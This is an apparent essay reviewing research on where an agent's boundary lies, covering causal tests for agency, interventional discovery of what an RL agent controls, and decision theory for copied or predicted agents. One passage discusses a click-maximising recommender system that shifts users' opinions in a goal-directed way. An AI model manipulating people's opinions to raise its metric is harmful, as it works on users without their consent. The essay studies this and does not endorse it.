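Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent under this definition because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

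To test for this, an experimenter needs variables for the rules of a situation as well as for the events in it. *Object-level* variables record what happens in one trial. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its parents. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect each other, but Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between them. A graph that shows both kinds of variable is called a *mechanised causal graph*.

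Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It heads left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so the square it reaches (X) is the one it chose only 75% of the time. Otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left.

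The object-level graph is D → X → U. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule (D̃), the slipperiness of the ice (X̃) and the usual position of the cheese (Ũ). An experimenter can change one of these at a time:

- If she puts the cheese on the left in 90% of trials, the mouse learns to head left, so she draws an arrow Ũ → D̃.
- If she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, it does best to head left and slide right. This gives X̃ → D̃.
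- If she changes the mouse's rule, the ice and the position of the cheese stay as they were, so no arrow runs from D̃ to X̃ or Ũ.

The arrows between mechanisms run from consequences to actions, the opposite direction to D → X → U. The mouse learns from earlier trials, so this doesn't require influence to travel back in time. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese in a single trial, the mouse would head right as usual. So she has to change a mechanism for many trials and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles.

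She can then work out what the mouse wants. If she gives it cheese regardless of where it is, its decision rule stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The arrow Ũ → D̃ always passes this check, because the cheese affects nothing else in the graph. But the arrow disappears if she carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, because its choice then has no effect on where it ends up.

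Kenton and colleagues call an arrow W̃ → Ṽ *terminal* if it remains when W has no effects but disappears when V has no effects. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. Here D is the decision, U is the utility, and X is neither. In larger graphs, decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

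This procedure shows where the agent acts on the world and what it is trying to achieve. The parents of a decision also show what information the agent uses. But the graph has no node for the mouse's body, so it doesn't show where the body ends.

### One agent or two?

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions:

- each agent's decisions affect its own utility, and no chain of decisions and utilities links separate agents;
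- agents choose the best available policy after every intervention;
- agents always break ties in the same way;
- only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way she likes.

The last assumption is demanding, and weaker interventions can fail to reveal an agent. If the experimenter makes the ice only a little worse, so that the mouse reaches its chosen square 60% of the time, heading right still gives it a 58% chance of cheese. The mouse therefore has no reason to change its rule, and the experimenter might conclude that it can't.

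The number of experiments is also a problem. To show that one variable doesn't influence another, the basic version of the procedure has to try every setting of the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that is up to 262,144 settings for each of 380 ordered pairs. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist, but these usually need further assumptions.

The first assumption matters most for boundaries. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a person, where both have the same utility but only the person knows what they want. The procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It finds two agents in an *actor-critic* system, a learning program in which one component chooses actions and the other predicts their reward, because the components have different objectives. A graph of the system with fewer variables shows one agent, which Kenton and colleagues also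 consider accurate. The method therefore separates agents by their objectives, so the boundaries it finds need not match those between bodies.

This definition can also place much of an agent outside the device that acts. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy that training produces. A fixed policy with a memory might be an exception if it could detect that its actions had new effects and adjust.

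In a comment on *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), a forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He would like to develop a narrower notion of "proper agents", which adapt without anyone having to redesign, retrain or re-evolve them. This notion would be more useful for finding boundaries, because an account that extends a thermostat to its design team, or a knee to its evolutionary history, does little to locate the boundary of the thermostat or the knee.

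### Different variables, different verdicts

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer example to show that whether a variable is labelled a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the graph includes. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. When the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is its utility. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If she leaves out the correctness of the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

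These verdicts are consistent because T̃ has a different meaning in each graph. When B is present, T̃ is the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers. When B is absent, it is the probability of getting each kind of thermometer, which includes the designer's choice. But a reader who saw only the graph without B could easily mistake the thermometer for the agent.

Carey's main objection is that a physical system's variables don't come already sorted into events and mechanisms. A mouse's decision rule is presumably stored in its brain, and the brain's state is also part of what happens in each trial. Everitt replies that repetition provides a natural way to sort them, because a modeller who knows the events of each round can derive the mechanisms from how later rounds depend on earlier ones.

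Roman Leventov, commenting on *Discovering Agents* on the forum LessWrong, finds this too simple for agents that reflect, because a person can change their policy after a single event, in the middle of a round, so events can influence mechanisms directly. He also argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism or observe it separately from the events, it exists only in the modeller's imagination. Everitt accepts that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He values the definition mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes informal arguments about agents more precise.

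Later work has discussed both the definition and its dependence on variables. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its own definition of agency on the earlier one and adds that adaptation should maintain or improve the system's performance. This condition rules out systems that merely change when their surroundings do, but applying it requires already knowing the objective, which the original procedure is meant to discover.

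*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Kenton and colleagues. It takes four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts in pursuit of that goal. It argues that checking any of them requires an arbitrary choice, such as which causal variables to use or which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

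The objection seems too strong. Two laboratories that agree on the variables and how to set them should get the same answer about whether a rule responds to its consequences. "Arbitrary" also seems too strong, because some choices are better than others. A modeller should avoid variables that nobody can measure or set, and Kenton and colleagues specify what counts as adaptation. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same, so it doesn't adapt. Carey's problem of telling the rule from the output in a system that nobody designed remains open.

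### What actions can change

A reinforcement learning agent receives a list of numbers at every step, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its actions may not affect some of these numbers, or *dimensions*. Liu and colleagues define the agent's *causal sphere of influence* as the set of dimensions for which some intervention on its actions changes the distribution of later values.

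Correlation is a poor guide to this set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a hidden cause C affects both an action a and a distractor d, while the action affects a state s:

a = C + noise, d = C + noise, s = βa + noise.

Let β be 1, let C have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 0.1 in a and d, and 1 in s. The action then shares about 1.26 bits with the distractor and only 0.54 bits with the state. A method that ranks dimensions by mutual information would therefore rank the distractor above the state, even though the agent can't affect the distractor. But if an experimenter sets a to 2, s averages 2 and d still averages 0. C is a hidden common cause of a and d, like the coin that both V and E copied.

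Their method, *Interventional Boundary Discovery*, uses the agent's own actions as the intervention:

1. Run 80 trials of 200 steps with a simple policy whose actions rise and fall regularly and respond weakly to the agent's state.
2. Run another 80 trials in which every action is random and unrelated to anything else.
3. For each dimension, test whether its average change over 1, 5 or 10 steps differs between the two sets of trials. The longer intervals can reveal effects that take time to appear.
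4. Keep the dimensions that differ significantly, after correcting for the large number of tests.

This takes 2 × 80 × 200 = 32,000 steps. The agent then learns its task from the remaining dimensions, for another 300,000 steps in the main experiments.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks. Each task had between 5 and 24 true dimensions, to which they added 6, 50 or 100 distractors. They compared the method with an *oracle* that received only the true dimensions. The table gives the average reward over five training runs in some of the harder settings.

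| Task and number of distractors | All dimensions | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by intervention | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run, 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| reacher_hard, 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| finger_spin, 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| walker_walk, 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| hopper_hop, 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The method reportedly matched the oracle in 11 of 12 settings, with the widest gap in finger_spin. That count is a little generous because it includes hopper_hop, where even the oracle learned almost nothing. Removing distractors also doesn't always help. In walker_walk with 50 distractors, the agent did best when it kept every dimension. But the results for cheetah_run and reacher_hard are strong, especially because the mutual-information method was given the number of dimensions to keep and the interventional method was not.

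In these tasks, no hidden cause linked the distractors to the actions. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested 12 distractors that shared a hidden cause with the agent's actions. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 when a method keeps exactly the right dimensions. The interventional method scored 0.949, while mutual information fell from 0.919 without the hidden cause to 0.403 with it. Confounding explains only part of that fall, because mutual information scored only 0.724 when the hidden cause affected the actions but not the distractors.

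The method relies on four assumptions. Each dimension must be either under the agent's influence or independent of it, although in a separate test the method also detected dimensions in which the agent caused only about 5% of the variation. The experimenter must be able to override the agent's actions, which is easy in a simulation but can be dangerous with a real machine. The causal structure must stay the same during the trials. Every influence must affect the statistic that the experimenter compares.

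This last assumption can fail in ordinary ways. The standard version of the test measures how much a dimension changes from step to step, so it misses effects that only raise or lower the dimension's average. Liu and colleagues built six dimensions affected only in this way into each of three tasks, and the test found at most 7% of them on average. When they also compared averages, it found them all. Regulation is harder to deal with. If a robot opens a window and a thermostat replaces the lost heat, the room's temperature may look the same under ordinary and random actions. The test would then leave the temperature out of the robot's sphere of influence, although opening the window does affect it.

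### Control and membership

Interventional Boundary Discovery finds a boundary between what an agent can and can't affect, which usually lies well outside the agent. In finger_spin, for example, a simulated finger has to spin a separate object, and the object's motion falls inside this boundary along with the finger's own.

Suppose a robot learns to throw a ball to a person. One can ask three questions about each thing involved:

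| | Would it adapt its policy? | Do the robot's actions affect it? | Is it part of the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's learning program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's arm | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ball | No | Yes | No |
| The person catching the ball | Yes | Yes | No |
| The serial number on the robot's case | No | No | Yes |

The first two questions have the same answers for the arm as for the ball, and the same answers for the learning program as for the person. So even an experimenter who knew exactly what adapts and what the robot controls could not tell from that which things are part of the robot.

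Together, the two tests help identify what an agent is trying to control. A pedestrian who accidentally kicks a pebble affects it but wouldn't walk differently if pebbles rolled further. Kenton and colleagues suggest using adaptation to distinguish incidental from goal-directed influence. They apply this to a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If the model learns from past clicks, a change in how recommendations alter people's opinions will change its predictions, and so the system's policy. By this test, the system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis found no incentive for it to do so.

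Causal separation doesn't settle what belongs to an agent either. If an experimenter holds the robot's arm still, its program can't move the ball. If she holds the ball still, the arm can't use it to knock over a bottle. The arm separates the program from the ball, and the ball separates the arm from the bottle, so both pass as boundaries. Abel and colleagues cite a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of what a person acts and observes with, depending on the activity. They also mention a learning program whose boundary could contain a whole neural network or only its last few layers. The choice can affect quantities such as the best policy.

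Some researchers have proposed self-maintenance as a criterion for what belongs to an agent. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) studies simulated agents made of predefined nodes, but acknowledges that a deeper account would have to determine which nodes make up the agent. It suggests that an agent might be an open physical system that defines and maintains its own causal borders and whose actions originate within it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a system as autonomous when it regenerates the constraints that constitute it, and treats this as a separate condition from pursuing goals or anticipating events.

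An experimenter could test this criterion by causing damage and seeing what the system repairs. A cell can reseal its membrane but doesn't repair a grain of sand it has pushed aside, so repair is a promising way to tell a body from the things it moves. Repair alone isn't enough, though, because beavers repair their dams, which few people would call parts of a beaver. The criterion also gives an odd result for the robot, which repairs neither its arm nor its program. One could accept that the robot has no boundary of its own, only the one its owner gave it, but then self-maintenance can't be used to find the boundaries of most machines.

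### If nobody can intervene

Someone who can only watch the mouse sees it head right every time and find cheese in 70% of trials. A mouse that wants cheese, a mouse that prefers the right-hand square, and a clockwork mouse that can't turn left would all produce the same records. Abel and colleagues point out that a goal under which every outcome is equally good is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer needs further assumptions to infer a goal. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of when observation alone can reveal an agent to future work.

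Changes that nobody planned can sometimes replace an experiment. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems in which the agent's decision doesn't alter its environment, such as classification, one can infer the causal structure of everything that affects the agent's utility from its best policies under a large enough range of changes to the environment. The result doesn't apply to the mouse, whose decisions do alter its environment. It also requires knowing the agent's policy under every combination of a wide range of changes. Only a few of these changes occur naturally, and rarely one at a time. If mice in another valley head left, this may be because the cheese there is usually on the left, or because they descend from mice that always turned left.

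Accidental randomness can also help show what an agent controls. If an animal's muscles sometimes twitch for no external reason, the animal probably influences whatever reliably changes after a twitch. An observer has to know that nothing in the surroundings causes both the twitches and the changes, which the records alone can't establish. Even ruling out a hidden cause may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues switched off the hidden cause in their confounding test, mutual information identified the right dimensions nearly as well as intervention did. But it did far worse in their main tasks, which had no hidden cause either. Some distractors in those tasks drifted during each trial, which was enough to correlate them with the actions.

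Injuries provide some evidence about what is part of an agent. A biologist who sees a lizard regrow a tail it lost to a predator learns that the lizard maintains its tail, and doesn't need to cut the tail off to find out.

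## Where does an agent end if it has been copied or predicted?

A program can run on many machines at once. Suppose an engineer installs the same decision-making program on two robots, sends them to different cities and never lets them communicate. Each robot later faces the same yes-or-no choice and, apart from occasional faults, chooses whatever the program outputs.

On the causal account, the two robots are two agents because forcing one robot's choice doesn't affect the other's. On the probabilistic account, their choices are still dependent, like the two noisy copies of one coin toss. Knowing every signal that reached each robot in its city would not remove this dependence, so a blanket around one robot has to include what the two have in common.

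Knowing the program's text may not be enough to make the two robots' choices independent for an observer. If she can calculate the program's output from its text, only the faults remain uncertain, and the choices are independent. But if she can read the program without being able to work out what it will do, one robot's choice is still evidence about the other's, so her blanket has to include the program's output. Standard probability theory can't represent this difference, because it assumes that people know everything that follows logically from what they know.

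In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant reasons that if a boundary is what screens an agent off from its environment, the history of the agent's development might be part of the boundary. For the robots, that history includes the day the engineer installed the program. This boundary is unusual because part of it is in the past, so the engineer can no longer repair or breach that part as she could a wall.

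Critch's infiltration measure uses probabilities too, but it treats the robots as two organisms. It conditions on a robot's full present state, which already includes the program and its inputs, so knowing the other robot's state doesn't improve the forecast. But a robot that is still deciding doesn't yet know what its own program will output. In a related comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Garrabrant says that the boundary as the agent sees it only partly screens off the environment.

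### The twin prisoner's dilemma

This difference affects what an agent should do. Suppose twins running the same program must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each twin cares only about its own payoff, and whichever option one chooses, the other chooses the same option 90% of the time.

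If a twin treats its choice as evidence about the other's, its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability p that the other twin cooperates stays fixed, and the payoffs are

cooperate: 2p
defect: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting is then better by 1, whatever p is.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that one takes it, so it recommends cooperating here, as it would whenever the twins' choices match more than 75% of the time. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected effects, so it recommends defecting. The two theories differ on where the agent ends. The causal theory places the other twin in the environment, which it holds fixed while comparing the agent's options. The evidential theory lets anything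 correlated with the action vary along with it.

Some philosophers have taken the evidential answer to mean that a person can act through a copy. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in a deterministic universe and asks whether he controls the double's limbs as well as his own, so that he throws two stones whenever he throws one. *Can you control the past* proposes that someone can put a message on such a twin's whiteboard by writing it on her own. A commenter objects that at the level of atoms there are no choices or causes, only matter obeying equations of motion. But that argument would also rule out choosing what to write on one's own whiteboard.

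Garrabrant connects this dispute to factors. Once a modeller has factored the world into an agent and an environment, she can hold the environment fixed and vary the agent, which tells her what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Boundaries vs Frames* he says that the factorisation supplies all of an agent's counterfactuals in this way. For the twins there are two natural factorisations, which describe the same four possible outcomes:

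| What varies | What stays fixed | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| This twin's choice | The other twin's choice | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| This twin's choice | Whether the choices match | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Garrabrant's factored sets require factors to be independent. The twins' choices are not independent, so they can't be the factors, which favours the second row. If the twins always made the same choice, only two of the four outcomes would be possible, so the first row would not be available.

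But the same argument would apply to correlations unrelated to copying. In the *smoking lesion* problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits to Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If smoking and cancer go together 90% of the time, a smoker could treat that correlation as fixed and conclude that she should quit to avoid cancer. Independence alone therefore doesn't distinguish a copy from a coincidence or a shared cause.

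### Deciding for every copy

Yudkowsky and Soares developed *functional decision theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to try to separate these cases. The theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function, and the agent chooses the output that would have the best results. When the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a change in everything else that computes the same function.

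Yudkowsky and Soares compare twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly does too, because both depend on the same sum. Their colours aren't linked in this way. If both happen to be pink, buying a green one instead would not have changed the other's colour. A lesion is like the colour because it doesn't calculate what the smoker will decide, so under the theory she can smoke.

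Suppose the twin making the decision always carries out the function's output and the other twin does so 90% of the time. The expected payoffs are again 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Functional and evidential decision theory agree here, but for different reasons.

They disagree about *XOR blackmail*, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A homeowner may have termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether she does, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

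- she has no termites and will pay;
- she has termites and will not pay.

Once the letter has arrived, paying would be strong evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Causal and functional decision theory recommend refusing, because neither the payment nor the function that produces it affects whether there are termites. Refusing seems right, so the case counts against the view that an agent controls everything correlated with its action.

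Prediction works much like copying. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take just a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If we condition on the agent's choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, but if we hold the contents fixed, taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

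Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box because the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. The twin could also be a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. Critch writes in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that an agent reasoning this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs its function and regards all of them as itself.

### What counts as the same function?

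Critch thinks the theory is promising but objects that it only moves the problem of boundaries from physical space to the space of possible algorithms. Two nearly identical algorithms still have to recognise, or decide, that they implement the same function. He argues that this requires specifying what counts as each algorithm's inputs, outputs, inside and outside.

Two systems can depend on the same computation without sharing code, as when calculators of different designs compute the same sum. Matching behaviour is not enough to establish this dependence. A machine that always cooperates gives the same output as an agent that cooperates after long thought, but the machine would still cooperate if the agent's reasoning had ended differently.

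The twins may also run the function on different inputs, for example if one knows that it is in Paris and the other knows that it is in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation has a separate variable for each input, so linking the two variables requires a further assumption.

Garrabrant would probably accept that the problem moves to algorithms, since he thinks it belongs there. He describes decision theory as partly an effort to take concepts that people understand for physical organisms and extend them to *informational organisms*, such as memes and algorithms, which he expects to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He adds that even when an organism is physical, physical objects aren't a reliable guide to its boundary if its environment predicts it. This is a good reason to look for boundaries among algorithms, but it doesn't give a rule for drawing them.

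### A causal graph for logical dependence

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw two graphs of the twins, both of the kind used for the mouse on the ice. Each twin has a choice and a decision rule that determines it. In the physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both rules. Intervening on one rule changes how the code compiles on one machine, which affects only that machine's twin. In the *logical-causal* graph, the intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from one twin's rule to the other's.

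"Change the twin's rule" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol". The causal account gives one boundary or two, depending on which operation the modeller means.

The graphs also show whether a theory is *updateless*, meaning that it chooses a rule for responding to observations without first taking the actual observation into account. MacDermott and colleagues combine this option with each way of evaluating a choice. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is there, and the predictor put it there only if she expected the agent to take one box on seeing it.

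| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional, as usually defined | One box | One box | Cooperate |

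Updateless causal decision theory shows how predictors differ from copies. A predictor bases her forecast on the agent's decision rule, so information about the rule must have left the agent before she made the forecast. The forecast is therefore a physical effect of the rule, though not of the agent's later choice. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, nothing has to pass from one copy to the other, so a copy that intervenes only on its own physical rule still has no reason to cooperate.

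To use the logical-causal graph, an agent needs to know what would happen if its function had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn this from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, and say that finding it is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

For twins made from one file, an engineer could partly solve the problem by editing the file before installing it and observing how both twins behave. This would not work for two programs that independently arrived at the same function, as human and alien calculators might. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless evidential decision theory as an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it needs only observed correlations and the two seem to differ only in problems that may not be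 well defined.

### The causal decision theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept that cooperative twins do better than defecting ones and still recommend defecting. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this with the case of someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed and can't change that. It might be good to build an agent that refuses blackmail, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational for her now.

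Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz answers that causal decision theorists don't consider Newcomb's problem fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. The two sides disagree about whether the agent controls the contents, so comparing winnings can't settle where the agent ends.

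Schwarz also objects to imagining that a function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If the function in fact outputs "cooperate", then supposing that it outputs "defect" implies that the other twin both defects and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This reply helps while an agent is unsure what it will decide, but their theory also has to work for an agent that is nearly certain.

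They make a similar charge against causal decision theory, saying that using it is like imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer while the sum stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that a causal decision theorist can imagine that the agent's function really does output the other choice. This reply works less well for twins, because if the function has a different output, the other twin's choice can stay the same only if that twin malfunctions.

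Another of Schwarz's replies explains cooperation without extending the agent's boundary. If each twin cares as much about the other's payoff as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, a mismatch 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the other twin does, so causal decision theory recommends it. The two explanations differ on what a twin will do if it learns that the other has already cooperated. A twin that cares about the other will still cooperate, while a selfish evidential twin will defect.

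Schwarz accepts that a caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. This defence is reasonable for people but weaker for AI systems because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code.

In Schwarz's *Procreation* example, a man's functional boundary extends far enough to include a decision that his father made before he existed. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, so under the theory he should have them.

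A commenter argues that the story is contradictory, because every earlier ancestor would have faced the same problem. Schwarz replies that he meant the link between father and son to be only probable. The version of functional decision theory that updates on observations seems to avoid the problem, because the man knows that he exists. It still recommends cooperating with a twin, so one can extend an agent's boundary to its copies without ignoring what the agent has seen.

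### Influence through the agent's own model

An agent can contain a model of a predictor, just as a predictor contains a model of the agent. In an online discussion of Critch's boundaries, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that such a model can influence the agent in a way that no causal barrier can stop. An agent trying to understand its surroundings may build a model of something hostile. If the model is accurate enough and free to run its own computations, it could manipulate the agent from inside. Nesov compared this to writing a malicious program from clues and guesses and then running it on one's own computer.

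For example, suppose a prisoner in a sealed cell works out that a gang would punish her family if she talked, so she keeps quiet. The gang has sent her no message. If an experimenter changed the gang's plans but held fixed everything that reached the cell, she would behave the same way, so the gang has no influence on her by the causal test. Infiltration is also zero, because her present state already includes her model of the gang. Yet if she has reasoned correctly, her behaviour depends on how the gang makes decisions, much as the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on how the agent makes decisions.

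On the functional account, the gang's boundary therefore extends into the prisoner's head. If the gang also models her accurately, her boundary extends into its members' heads, and neither boundary contains only its owner. A causal decision theorist can say more simply that the prisoner's own beliefs caused her silence. Nesov partly agrees, since he considers such an attack more the defender's own fault.

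The safest defence he suggests is for an agent to live inside a computation that receives no outside input and contains only safe things, perhaps until it has matured enough to handle more. He doubts that people understand their own minds well enough to rule out this vulnerability in themselves.
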